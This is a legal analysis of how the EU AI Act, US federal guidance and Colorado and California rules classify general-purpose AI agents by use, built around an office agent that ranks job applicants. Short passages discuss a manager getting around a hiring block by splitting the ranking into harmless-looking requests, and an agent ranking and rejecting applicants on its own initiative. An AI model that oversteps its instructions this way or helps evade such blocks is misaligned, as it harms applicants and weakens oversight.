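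But BSA overstates what the draft requires. It says a system is high-risk unless the provider "consistently prevents every such use". Paragraph 12 is about whether the provider's materials limit or exclude high-risk uses, and it does not require the provider to make them impossible. A general-purpose system can therefore stay outside the high-risk tier if its provider states plainly that high-risk uses are excluded or limited.

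The user-centred reading also fits badly with the definition of intended purpose in Article 3(12), which refers to the provider's intention and counts sales claims as evidence of it. A company that advertises an agent for everything has therefore expressed an intention. Under BSA's approach, it could sell the agent to every personnel department in Europe without the agent counting as high-risk, while each customer became responsible for a system whose training data it had never seen. The Commission has the better argument where the provider's description is open-ended, but BSA's is stronger where a provider has clearly excluded a use and a customer goes ahead anyway.

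### Human review and linked agents

The office agent's ranking still falls under Annex III even if a manager checks every rejection email. The European Commission explains in paragraph 70 that human involvement can't change the purpose of a system, so "it has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk". The law firm Wilson Sonsini draws the same conclusion in *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026), noting that the high-risk tier is not limited to systems that take decisions.

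Under paragraph 71, human involvement plays a minor role in the exemptions. It can help show that the agent's task is narrow or preparatory, or that the agent only improves work a person has finished. But a provider can't obtain an exemption for an agent "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement". The manager's involvement can support an exemption if the manager ranks the applicants and the agent then corrects the spelling in the notes, but not if the agent ranks them and the manager clicks "approve".

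Under paragraph 75, linked agents count as one system when their actions "serve in conjunction an intended high-risk purpose". A date-correcting agent that would be exempt by itself loses the exemption when it feeds a ranking agent in a hiring product. A component can remain exempt under paragraph 76 if it is separable and its output doesn't materially influence the individual case.

Paragraph 90 is broader than paragraph 75. It removes the exemption from a system that is part of "complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems", without repeating that they must serve a high-risk purpose. A literal reading could deny the exemption to a component of almost any agent. Paragraph 90 also cites paragraph 72, which is about natural persons, when it presumably means paragraph 75. The Commission probably intends the narrower wording of paragraph 75.

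BSA objects to the whole approach to linked systems because a company that makes a harmless component could face high-risk obligations if another company, which it doesn't control, builds the component into a hiring tool. This concern is fair for paragraph 90, which classifies the component itself. Paragraph 75 classifies the combination and doesn't state who its provider is. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may settle the matter.

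### Claiming an exemption under Article 6(3)

If the intended purpose includes a listed use, the provider can still seek one of the four exemptions in Article 6(3). If one applies, the European Commission requires no separate assessment of whether a significant risk remains. But the Commission interprets all four narrowly, on the principle that an exempt system should not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The law firm Osborne Clarke warns in *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) that the exemptions could be narrower than many providers expect.

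The exemption for narrow procedural tasks covers changing the format or structure of data and sorting it into fixed categories, but not making value judgements about it. For example, it covers an agent filing documents under "identity" or "travel", but not labelling them "useful" or "less useful", scoring them or ranking them.

The exemption for improving completed work applies only when a person has already reached a result and the agent refines it without changing anyone's rights or position. The Commission notes that the legislators chose the word "improve" rather than "review". The exemption covers an agent that polishes a finished promotion report, but not one that reads the report and proposes a different rating.

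An agent may also compare completed decisions with earlier ones and point out discrepancies. It must explain them so that a person can review the case properly. It may not work out new criteria from old decisions and propose its own assessment. The manager could ask it to check last year's hiring decisions for inconsistencies, using anonymised records, but not to apply last year's pattern to this year's applicants.

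Preparatory work is exempt when it gives the decision-maker general material, such as relevant legal provisions or internal guidelines. A specific recommendation on the case is too close to the decision to be exempt. For example, an agent that retrieves the company's hiring policy is doing preparatory work, but it makes an assessment if it adds that "candidate 12 seems the best fit".

Systems that profile people can't use any of these exemptions, so a provider claiming one must also check whether its system uses personal data to evaluate something about a person. Sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, but inferring from those facts how well they would do a job is. Profiling people other than the applicants also counts. In one of the Commission's examples, a system that checks hiring decisions for inconsistencies loses its exemption because it also evaluates the recruiters.

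A general-purpose agent is hard to exempt under Article 6(3) because the exemption applies to whole systems, not individual uses. The office agent's tidying, scheduling and acknowledgement emails might each qualify on their own. But if ranking applicants is also part of its intended purpose, the agent profiles people and the whole product is high-risk, even when it is correcting date formats for a customer who never hires anyone. The provider can keep the harmless uses out of the high-risk category only by removing ranking from the intended purpose or selling it as a separate product.

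### Recording the result

The written reasoning behind an exemption has to cover the intended purpose, why the system falls within Annex III, which exemption applies and why, and why the system doesn't profile people. In the 2026 amendments, the European Parliament and Council kept the duties to document and register an exempt system but reduced the information needed for registration. The Commission encourages business customers to check the EU database of registered systems before they buy.

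These duties apply only to systems that fall within Annex III but are exempt from the high-risk tier. A provider that excludes every listed use from its system's intended purpose has no exemption to document and nothing to register. Excluding a use therefore takes less paperwork than claiming an exemption for it, and leaves less for the public to inspect.

Even so, a provider without a file would be in a weak position if an authority asked questions. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a compliance vendor's guide, advises that a classification contrary to the guidelines needs a file explaining the reasoning. For the office agent, that file could hold the inventory, copies of all the sales and legal materials, and a short explanation for each Annex III use that the agent could serve. The copies need dates because the marketing department may later change the materials.

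Which authority supervises an agent depends on who developed the model it runs on. Under the 2026 amendments, the Commission's AI Office generally supervises a system when the same company or corporate group developed both the system and its general-purpose model. If a software firm builds the office agent on another company's model, a national authority supervises the firm. Authorities can order a provider to bring a misclassified system into compliance, and can impose penalties if the provider chose the lower tier to avoid the high-risk rules.

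### A draft that could still change

The European Commission extended the consultation on the draft from 23 June 2026 to 23 July, the closing date given in its *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. *Draft High-Risk Guidelines*, an issue of the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, reports that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year. As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have done so.

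Business groups have mostly complained that the draft guidelines are too broad. *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns* (Borak, 2026) reports their concern that the draft leaves legal uncertainty and could place general-purpose AI in the high-risk category. The Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, a civil-society organisation, also asked for clearer interpretations of key provisions and warned that several examples could lead to inconsistent application (CADE, *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission’s draft guidance*).

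Both sides therefore want more certainty, although they may disagree about what the rule should be. The sentence in paragraph 12 about feasible and foreseeable uses is an obvious candidate for change, since BSA has asked for its deletion. Even without it, an open description would still bring in high-risk uses under the preceding sentence. A provider is unlikely to regret writing clear exclusions now, whether or not the sentence is deleted.

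### Three descriptions of the same agent

Suppose the provider of the office agent is choosing between three ways to sell it. In all three cases, the model is the same and the manager wants to rank the same forty applicants.

| Product description | Likely classification under the draft | Main cost to the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Open: "any office task", with no exclusions | High-risk | Full compliance |
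| Excluded in the terms only: the terms bar evaluating applicants, while the website still offers "any office task" | Probably high-risk | Possible reclassification after sale |
| Excluded and blocked: every document rules out the Annex III uses, and the software refuses them | Not high-risk | Lost features and wrong refusals |

With the open description, ranking applicants is feasible and easy to foresee, and no exemption applies because ranking people on their suitability is profiling. The provider can advertise everything the agent does, but must meet the high-risk requirements from 2 December 2027. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports a Commission estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 in additional compliance costs for certain high-risk systems. Spread over a thousand business customers, the higher figure is about €40 each. A company that builds an agent only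 for its own staff would pay the whole amount.

That estimate may be too low for an agent with an open description. A provider of CV-screening software has to show that its product is accurate and properly tested for one use. The open agent's purpose could also include scoring borrowers, marking exams and assigning shifts, each of which needs different data and tests. Customers would also take on duties, even those who only want meeting summaries.

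The missing technical standards make the cost harder to predict. A high-risk system that follows harmonised standards is presumed to comply with the corresponding requirements. But the European Parliament's research service reports that only one such standard, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026. The others were still in development.

Excluding hiring only in the terms is the cheapest choice at first. If the website also shows the agent producing a shortlist, the exclusion clearly fails. If the website only promises help with any office task, the exclusion is probably still too weak, because the limit doesn't appear across all the materials. BSA would give the contract more weight. Until the Commission or a court agrees with BSA, the provider risks having to do the compliance work anyway, in a hurry and with customers already using the product, and it may also face a penalty.

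The provider could instead repeat the exclusion in every document without building a technical block. Paragraph 12 as drafted seems to allow this, since it doesn't mention technical measures. A block makes the classification safer because it makes the excluded use less feasible and shows that the provider is serious about the exclusion. The draft sets no standard for how well a block must work.

By blocking hiring uses, the provider gives up sales to customers who want help selecting candidates. A crude filter that refuses anything mentioning applicants would also stop the agent from scheduling interviews or organising CVs, both of which the Commission would exempt. Blocking hiring alone is also not enough, because credit scoring and the other listed uses would remain part of the agent's intended purpose unless the provider excluded them too.

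The block also has to detect a ranking when the manager splits the task into four requests that each look harmless. The classification that the provider completes before sale therefore depends partly on software that runs during the session. If the manager gets round the block, the ranking is misuse under paragraph 10, and the agent stays out of the high-risk tier. The forty applicants have still been through an automated selection, and someone may have become responsible for it by changing the agent's purpose.

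## Assigning responsibility when the use changes after deployment

A company that buys an AI agent is normally its deployer, and deployers have fewer duties than providers. But under Article 25(1), set out on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, the company becomes the provider of a high-risk system in three situations.

| What the customer does | Example for a supermarket chain |
|---|---|
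| Puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market | Rebadges a vendor's CV-screening tool as its own |
| Makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, which stays high-risk | Adds video analysis of candidates to that tool |
| Modifies the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk | Turns a general office agent into a tool for ranking applicants |

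The customer then takes on the duties in Article 16. The first one listed in EdLaw's *Obligations of providers and deployers* is to make sure the system meets all the high-risk requirements. For rebranding, the two companies can divide the duties differently by contract. Article 25(1) does not provide for this in the other two situations.

The provider's responsibility for the office agent could shift in this way only if the agent was not already high-risk. If the firm sold it for "any office task" without exclusions, ranking applicants would already be part of its purpose under the Commission's draft guidelines. The manager's request would then not change that purpose, and the firm would remain the provider.

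The wording leaves a loophole because it refers to a system that "has not been classified as high-risk". Under a literal reading, a firm that wrongly put its agent in a lower tier could pass responsibility to the first customer who used it to rank an applicant. An authority is unlikely to accept this reading because it would reward misclassification.

### Whether one prompt can change an agent's purpose

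*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), an issue paper for the think tank CERRE, describes a clear case of a new use making a company responsible as a provider. The company licenses a general-purpose system and builds a recruiting tool on it. The tool feeds a job description and a batch of CVs into a fixed prompt and returns a ranked shortlist. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even though it made no technical change to the licensed system.

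In the doubtful case, a company gives all its staff a general-purpose AI assistant. The HR department still screens and ranks candidates by hand. But it uses the assistant to summarise CVs, and some employees ask it for systematic comparisons of candidates' skills and degrees. Schnurr finds it unclear whether this use is close enough to a high-risk purpose to make the company a provider.

The manager in the office session goes further than that HR department by asking for an actual ranking, but has not built a tool and may never ask again.

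The wording of Article 25 partly supports the view that one prompt is enough. The article sets no minimum number of uses and doesn't specify who in the company must make the decision. The manager also acts for the company, and a rejected applicant is no better off if the ranking was improvised. BSA argues that any customer who uses a general-purpose system for a high-risk purpose has modified the system's purpose, which would lead to the same result.

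The definitions support the opposite view. An agent's intended purpose depends on the provider's materials, and a prompt doesn't change those. The manager's use fits better under reasonably foreseeable misuse, which on the European Commission's page of definitions includes departures from the intended purpose that "may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour".

Taken strictly, though, this argument would mean that no customer could ever modify a system's purpose, because only the provider's documents could set one. The part of Article 25(1) on modifying a system's purpose would then never apply to customers. A customer must therefore be able to give a system a purpose the provider did not set, as the company with the recruiting tool does.

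A deployer that becomes a provider has to carry out a conformity assessment, which the manager can't do during a session. Schnurr warns that a low threshold would turn many deployers into providers, which would conflict with the Act's aim of keeping duties proportionate to risk. CERRE's series received support or input from several of its members, including Microsoft, which sells an assistant of this kind. But a low threshold would also relieve vendors of responsibility, so it's not obvious which answer would suit Microsoft.

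Article 25 is probably most workable if read to mean that an organisation becomes the provider only when it adopts the new purpose. A single request that breaks company rules would be misuse. The supermarket would become the provider if its HR department saved the request as a template, or if head office knew that branches ranked applicants every week and let them continue. Article 25 does not specify where between these cases the supermarket becomes the provider. A drawback of this reading is that nobody would owe the forty applicants the protections of the high-risk tier after an isolated ranking. They would have to rely on other law, such as the data-protection rules on automated decisions.

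The European Commission is preparing guidelines on Article 25 that may settle the question, since they are meant to explain in more detail when each of the three situations arises. The Commission had apparently not published them by early December 2026.

### Private users

The student in the homework session isn't a deployer, so only the chatbot's provider has duties under the Act in that session. If a school supplied the chatbot for homework, the school would be a deployer, but the chatbot would still be in the transparency tier.

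The exclusion of private use depends on the activity, not on who pays for the account. A manager who pastes applicants' CVs into a personal chatbot subscription is using it professionally. The deployer is then either the manager or the employer, depending on whose authority the manager was acting under. An employer that had banned such accounts could argue that the manager acted without its authority.

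Responsibility is less clear when a private user moves into a listed use. A parent might, for example, ask a chatbot to rank the applicants for a babysitting job. Article 2(10), in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), exempts private users from the obligations of deployers. But Article 25(1) imposes the obligations of providers, and it applies to any "other third-party" as well as to deployers. The legislators are unlikely to have intended parents to carry out conformity assessments, so the Commission's guidelines should clear this up too.

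### What the original provider must hand over

Once a customer becomes the provider, the original provider no longer counts as the provider of "that specific AI system", but it must cooperate closely with the new one. Under the 2026 amendments to Article 25(2), it has to supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, explain known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted technical access, including for testing. A supermarket that wanted to turn the office agent into a hiring tool could therefore ask the firm where the agent's rankings tend to go wrong.

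The firm can avoid these duties if it has clearly specified that its system "is not to be changed into a high-risk AI system". This exemption is clumsily drafted. It sets aside the whole paragraph, including the rule that the original provider ceases to be the provider, but the rest of the sentence refers only to cooperating and handing over documents. The exemption presumably covers only those two duties.

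This release probably helps only a provider whose exclusion holds across all its materials, even though one clear sentence in the terms of service might satisfy Article 25(2). The agent must first be classified, and paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines rejects a bare disclaimer if the provider's other materials promote the excluded use. If the disclaimer fails under paragraph 12, the agent was high-risk from the day of sale. The customer therefore did not make it high-risk, and the provider keeps all its duties.

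Schnurr notes that it remains unsettled what form such a restriction should take, where it should appear, and whether it needs technical safeguards. A restriction may also leave the firm with some obligations. Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with its component suppliers covering the information and assistance it needs, with no equivalent exemption for suppliers that restrict use. If the supermarket built the office agent into a larger recruiting system, the firm might owe assistance as a supplier even after the restriction released it from the duty to cooperate as the original provider. According to Nannini and colleagues, a platform that neither restricts high-risk uses nor designs for them risks, at a minimum, taking on supplier duties.

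The original provider may not find out that the use has changed. According to Schnurr, the Act doesn't appear to require a company that modifies a system to notify the original provider, and a provider with many customers may be unable to see how they all use its product.

### Which authority supervises whom

Two authorities may have to supervise a single session. The European Commission's *Article 75*, as amended in 2026, gives the AI Office exclusive power over companies that sell agents built on their own models. It extends that power to deployers only if they belong to the same corporate group as the provider. Recital 31 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) leaves all other deployers to national authorities. If the supermarket used an agent sold by the company that made its model, the AI Office would supervise the seller and a national authority would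 supervise the supermarket.

Article 75 is unclear about what happens if the supermarket then becomes the provider. The AI Office's exclusive power applies to "the providers of those systems", which could now include the supermarket. The recital suggests that legislators wanted outside customers to stay under national supervision, and it would be odd if a manager's prompt could change which regulator supervises the supermarket.

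Article 75(2) covers general-purpose systems that deployers can use directly for at least one high-risk purpose. If national authorities have sufficient reason to think such a system doesn't comply with the Act, they must cooperate with the AI Office to evaluate it. Coverage depends on what deployers can do with the system, whatever the provider intended. But the provision triggers only an evaluation. It doesn't place the system in the high-risk tier or require the provider to watch for high-risk uses, so it offers little support for classifying agents by capability alone.

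The procedure is also slow compared with an agent's session. When a national authority asks the AI Office to look into a system over which the Office has exclusive power, the Office has up to four months to say whether it will act.

### Substantial modification

A system that is already high-risk needs a new conformity assessment if a later change is a substantial modification. Under Article 3(23), a change is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment, and if it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or modifies the intended purpose that the provider assessed.

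Schnurr illustrates this with a retailer that buys a tool for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The HR department starts using it to evaluate employees for promotion, feeds in attendance and performance data, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. Together these changes probably amount to a substantial modification. It is less clear whether smaller changes do, such as using the tool for every advertised job, lowering the shortlist cut-off through the vendor's own settings, or retraining it on the latest year of applications.

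A provider has some control over which changes count as substantial. Article 43(4) exempts changes in a system that continues to learn after sale if the provider determined those changes in advance and documented them. A broad initial assessment therefore takes more work at the start but leaves fewer substantial changes later.

None of this helps with an agent that begins in a lower tier, because it has had no conformity assessment to compare the change with. The only question is whether its purpose has changed, and that change may build up over many sessions. One branch manager uses the agent to rank applicants in March, others copy the request, and by September most branches do it, so the supermarket's adoption of the practice can't be traced to a single session. Schnurr asks the AI Office for guidance on such gradual changes. For high-risk systems, Schnurr also suggests periodic checks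 on whether many small updates have added up to a substantial modification, but acknowledges that these would add to the compliance burden.

### Behavioural drift that nobody can trace

A system can also change while its use stays the same. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents with "untraceable behavioral drift" cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements. In their view, the conformity assessment "degrades with each undocumented behavioral change".

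Under the Act, a conformity assessment covers the system as the provider assessed it. A later change that affects compliance requires a new assessment unless the provider planned for it. To tell whether a change requires a new assessment, the provider must be able to detect the change and compare it with the plan. Otherwise, it can't show that the original assessment still applies.

If an agent's rankings shift because of notes it has saved, its model and software may be the same as before, with only its inputs different. It is probably still too formal to say that the system hasn't changed, because the Act's definition of an AI system mentions adaptiveness after deployment, and Nannini and colleagues include accumulated memory in this. Article 43(4) also treats the effects of learning as changes.

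A provider can detect drift without being able to explain it. Suppose the office agent's provider keeps 200 invented job applications and has the agent rank them every month, using the memory it has built up at each customer. If the error rate and the differences in how it ranks men and women stay within limits set in the original assessment, the provider has evidence that compliance is unaffected, even if it can't say why candidate 12 moved up three places. This might work for a hiring tool, but it would be far harder for an agent sold for any office task, because the provider would need a separate set of tests for every listed use. The tests would also miss changes in behaviour that nobody thought to test for.

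A provider can also remove much of the problem by clearing the agent's memory after each session and keeping the model on one version, but then the agent won't remember how the customer's office works.

The conclusion holds for the agents it describes, partly because it describes them as having untraceable drift, and the Act requires high-risk systems to be traceable. How many agents on sale have such drift is a separate question. None of them can break these rules before the high-risk duties begin.

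Drift also makes responsibility harder to assign. Under Article 25(1), anyone who makes a substantial modification becomes a provider, but it is hard to say that anyone has made one when a customer's ordinary work gradually changes an agent's behaviour.

### Logs that only high-risk systems must keep

Three of the Act's duties could reveal that an agent had repeatedly moved into a higher tier. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically, including those relevant to identifying a possible substantial modification. *Article 26* requires deployers to monitor the system's operation and keep any logs they control for at least six months. *Article 72* requires providers to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, including data from deployers.

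Together these could work well for a recruitment tool that customers began using to decide promotions. The log would contain the new requests, the deployer would be monitoring them, and the provider would have to ask whether its assessment still held. But six months is a short time to keep records when the use changes slowly. The supermarket could delete the record of the first ranking, made in March, before anyone noticed the pattern in October.

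But all three duties apply only to high-risk systems. The office agent, with hiring properly excluded, is in a lower tier, so neither the firm nor the supermarket has to keep the records that would show it being used for hiring. Article 25(1) doesn't make knowledge a condition, so a company could become the provider of a high-risk system without realising it. If the supermarket has become one, the logging duties do apply, but it may need the logs to find out that they do.

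*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) is among the scholarly works that criticise the Act for assuming stable risks and fixed roles. The logging duties are open to that criticism because they depend on a classification that the logs might show to be wrong.

The supermarket has one relevant duty whatever the agent's tier. The 2026 amendments require all providers and deployers to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy. Training managers not to rank applicants with the office agent would count towards this, but it wouldn't show whether they complied. To find out, the supermarket would have to keep logs voluntarily or require them in its contract with the firm. The logs would need to include the managers' instructions as well as the agent's tool calls.

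### Who owes what in the office session

Suppose the firm built and sold the agent after the high-risk duties began, and the session takes place in 2028.

| Step | Agent sold for "any office task" | Agent sold with hiring excluded in every document |
|---|---|---|
| The agent corrects the dates | The firm owes a provider's high-risk duties and the supermarket a deployer's, because the whole product is high-risk | The firm has transparency duties, and the supermarket mainly has to support AI literacy |
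| The agent ranks the applicants | The firm is still the provider. The supermarket must have a competent person oversee the agent and must tell the applicants about its use | If this is an isolated request, it is probably misuse. If the supermarket has adopted the practice, it is the provider and needed a conformity assessment beforehand |
| The agent sends the rejections | The supermarket must report any serious incident to the firm and the authority | The emails change nobody's role |
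| Other branches copy the request | The firm's monitoring should cover the results | The supermarket looks more and more like the provider, but the logging duties begin only once it is one |

If the firm excludes hiring in its terms of service while its website suggests otherwise, the left-hand column probably applies.

A supermarket that becomes the provider in the right-hand column needs technical documentation for a conformity assessment, but the firm's exclusion releases the firm from its duty under Article 25(2) to supply that documentation. In practice, the supermarket would have to stop the rankings or buy a tool sold for recruitment.

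The table covers the case where the manager asked for a ranking. If the manager had written only "deal with the applications" and the agent had decided to rank them, it would not be obvious what to put in the right-hand column. The firm's documents rule out ranking, and the supermarket never requested it, so neither has clearly modified the agent's purpose. Schnurr considers Article 25(1)(c) poorly suited to agents whose purpose emerges from their own behaviour, and asks the AI Office to clarify how the provider and the customer should share responsibility for them.

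## Use categories in US rules and in company approvals

Several US rules on AI depend less on a product's purpose than on how much its output affects a decision about a person. This makes it much easier to classify the hardest case under Article 25, in which the agent itself decides to rank the applicants. But under some of these rules, the same ranking stays out of the higher tier if a manager reviews it properly.

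### The federal test for high-impact AI

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), usually called M-25-21, governs US federal agencies' own use of AI. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued the memorandum, which was still in use in August 2026. It doesn't bind private companies, so it would apply to the office session only if the manager worked for a federal agency.

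Under the memorandum, AI is "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests, such as civil rights, safety, and access to employment, housing or credit. OMB also lists 15 categories of use that it presumes to be high-impact, one of which covers hiring, promotion and pre-employment screening. An agency can rebut the presumption for a particular use by documenting its reasons and notifying its chief AI officer.

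High-impact uses require testing before deployment, an impact assessment, continued monitoring, staff training, human oversight, an appeals process and a way for users and the public to give feedback. An agency that can't comply must stop using that function. Small, temporary pilots are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them, and the officer can waive individual requirements for other uses.

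The memorandum suits general-purpose agents better than the EU Act does in one respect. Its requirements apply to the AI function in use rather than the whole information system, so an agency could treat ranking applicants as high-impact and correcting dates as ordinary clerical work. Under the EU Act, an Article 6(3) exemption has to cover the whole product.

OMB also counts a significant change in the context, scope or intended purpose of a use as a "significant modification", even if the software is unchanged. The agency must state in its impact assessment how it will reassess the system after such a change, and its monitoring must be able to detect changes in the context of use. But both duties apply only to uses that are already high-impact. An office agent approved for clerical work could start ranking applicants without any monitoring under the memorandum, which is the same gap as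 in the EU's logging rules.

### When human review changes the tier

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's personnel agency, applied the test to recruitment in August 2026. OPM's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026) treats screening, recommending and ranking candidates as presumptively high-impact. But OPM thinks these uses typically fall outside the definition if an official reviews the underlying record and reaches an independent conclusion. The decision is then based on the official's reasons rather than the AI's output.

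OPM calls this inquiry "functional, not formal". A use is high-impact if officials in practice ratify what the AI produces, even if the procedure includes a review, or if an official's written reasons merely repeat the AI's. These are OPM's views, developed in consultation with OMB, and each agency must still make its own determination.

In a federal office, the agent's ranking alone wouldn't determine the session's risk tier. The session could stay below the high-impact tier if the manager read all forty applications and recorded independent reasons for each rejection, but it would become high-impact if the manager simply accepted the list and told the agent to send the emails. The agent would take the same steps in both cases, so the agency would also need a record of the manager's review to tell them apart. Timing might help a little, since reading forty applications at five minutes each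 takes more than three hours, and an instruction to send the rejections ninety seconds after the ranking would be hard to reconcile with a full review.

The European Commission's draft guidelines take the opposite view, under which the manager's review has no effect on whether ranking is a high-risk use.

FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal* (2026) quotes Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-society group, who warns that a tool can have a large effect on an outcome and still escape the high-impact category, for example by summarising a candidate and recommending what to do. OPM partly answers this by expecting the official to consider the entire application, not just the summary. But reading the entire application reduces the time the AI saves, so an official who still saves a lot of time is probably relying on the AI, which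 makes the exemption less credible in those cases.

Human review also requires enough staff. In October 2026, an IT official at the Agriculture Department said cuts had made it "untenable" to keep a human in the loop (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*).

### Colorado's test of material influence

Colorado passed a law on "high-risk" AI systems in 2024 and replaced it before it took effect. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the governor signed the replacement on 14 May 2026. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it.

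Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) regulates automated decision-making technology when someone uses it to "materially influence" a consequential decision about a person's education, employment, housing, financial services, insurance, health care or essential government services. To meet that standard, the output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending. The law can therefore apply to an agent in one session but not in another.

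Suppose the supermarket chain does business in Colorado. Correcting the dates only organises information, and the law excludes tools that an individual uses solely for that. The agent comes under the law once the manager uses its ranking to choose between applicants. If the manager glanced at the ranking and threw it away, it would probably have influenced nothing. Sending the emails adds no consequential decision, because the law treats communicating a decision as routine. If the ranking influenced a rejection, the supermarket has 30 days to explain in plain language what the decision was and what part the AI played in it. The applicant can then ask for a human to reconsider, as far as that is commercially reasonable.

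The supermarket must also tell applicants about the technology before using it this way, which is difficult when the use begins mid-session. A prominent public notice is enough, so a company that plans to use AI in hiring can post one in advance. But a company that has forbidden managers to rank applicants with the agent has no reason to post a notice, so it would be in breach as soon as a manager ranked them anyway.

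The law also excludes technology that communicates in natural language to answer questions, make recommendations or generate content. This exclusion applies only if nobody has contracted, advertised, marketed, configured or intended the technology for use in a consequential decision, and an acceptable use policy prohibits that use. The law firm ZwillGen concludes that most general-purpose chatbots will fall outside the law if companies configure and govern them properly.

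The outcome is less clear when a manager ignores the policy. The supplier could argue that the technology still meets both conditions. But the text refers to technology "intended by a person" for such a decision, and the manager is a person who intended that use. The second reading seems better, since otherwise an employer could escape the law by adopting a policy that its managers routinely broke. The attorney general can write rules on the meaning of "materially influence", which might help settle such cases.

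Colorado also assigns responsibility more simply than Article 25 does. A developer owes documentation only if it marketed, configured or licensed the technology for consequential decisions. If the supermarket starts using an office agent for its own hiring, it takes on a deployer's duties but doesn't become the developer or need to carry out a conformity assessment. It must keep records for at least three years, compared with six months for logs under the EU Act. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and must usually allow 60 days to fix a violation that can be fixed.

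### California's two sets of rules

California would treat the manager's review differently depending on which of its rules applied.

In 2025, the California Privacy Protection Agency adopted regulations covering technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in significant decisions, including hiring, lending, housing and health care. Human involvement takes a use out of this category, but only if the person knows how to interpret the output, reviews it with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Businesses have until 1 January 2027 to meet the duties on automated decisions, which include notifying people beforehand.

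California's Civil Rights Council has separate employment regulations, in force since October 2025. They cover systems that make or facilitate employment decisions, so they would apply to the ranking even if the manager reviewed it carefully. The regulations make clear that the state's law against employment discrimination applies to such systems, but they don't ban them.

| Rule | What brings a use under it | When the office session would enter |
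|---|---|---|
| Federal memorandum | The output is a principal basis for the decision | When the manager accepts the ranking without an independent review |
| Colorado law | The output materially influences the decision | When the manager uses the ranking to choose |
| California privacy regulations | No person is meaningfully involved | When the manager rejects people without a proper review |
| California employment regulations | The system makes or facilitates the decision | When the agent ranks applicants for the manager |

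If the manager had written only "deal with the applications" and the agent had ranked and rejected people by itself, all four rules would probably apply, because the agent's output would have determined the result without anyone reviewing it. It wouldn't matter that neither the manager nor the supplier had planned a ranking.

These tests are also better at handling a task that the manager splits into harmless-looking steps, because an investigator can start from the rejection letter and work back to the marks for a missing driving licence or a long commute. But software monitoring the session may not detect that the marks will influence a decision until the manager asks for the letters, and by then any advance notice is late.

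None of the four would cover the homework session, because nobody uses the chatbot to make a decision about the student.

### Intended use in medical-device law

US medical-device law is closer to the EU's approach. Software can be a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) infers this intent from evidence such as labelling, advertising and the maker's statements. Congress excluded some software that supports health professionals, if they can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The exclusion doesn't cover software that advises patients.

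If the student in the homework session asked about chest pain, the answer might resemble a medical device's output, but the maker's intention would be the same as when the student asked about quadratic equations. A mid-session change therefore has little effect on the chatbot's legal status. Some state chatbot laws, however, require a response when the conversation shows signs of a crisis.

In *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like decision support* (*npj Digital Medicine*, 2025), Weissman and colleagues tested how easily general models produce this kind of output. They gave clinical scenarios to GPT-4 and Llama-3, neither of which had FDA authorisation as a medical device. Their prompts drew on the FDA's criteria for decision support that doesn't count as a device. Both models still readily gave device-like advice across a range of scenarios.

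The experiment is evidence against relying on a written instruction to keep a general model within its approved use. The researchers chose the scenarios, so the results don't show how often this happens in ordinary conversations. Both models are also now old.

The FDA revised its guidance on clinical decision support in January 2026 and relaxed its treatment of some software that gives professionals a single recommendation. The guidance still classifies software functions by their intended use. It has no procedure for reclassifying a general chatbot when one conversation turns to a diagnosis.

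### How a company approves an AI tool

In companies that control their staff's use of AI, a department typically asks to use a tool for a particular purpose. A reviewer then records the use in a register, assigns it a risk tier, specifies which data and software the tool may access, and sets a date to review the use again.

This works well for a tool with one job. With a general-purpose agent, the IT department may submit a single request for everyone, listing "office productivity" as the purpose. The approval then covers the product, though nobody has examined the hundreds of tasks staff will give it.

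Federal agencies must publish registers of their AI uses, so their methods are easier to study than private companies'. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) defines a use case as a "specific scenario" in which an agency develops, buys or uses AI. An agency could therefore have several entries for one agent. To keep the work manageable, OMB lets agencies report 20 common uses collectively, including sorting incoming email, drafting documents, summarising long reports and booking travel. Agencies must still report every high-impact use individually.

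That division is sensible, but a session can cross it without anyone adding an entry to the register. A manager might ask an agent to summarise a long report on a team's work, which a collective entry covers, and then ask which team member deserves promotion. The register would list only the summarising until somebody noticed the change, and agencies have to update it only once a year.

The form makes this harder to notice. Every individual entry can include the problem the AI is meant to solve, its outputs and its use of personal information. But the form requires answers about monitoring, independent review, fail-safes and appeals only for deployed high-impact uses. The register therefore needn't record how anyone would find out that a lower-tier use had changed.

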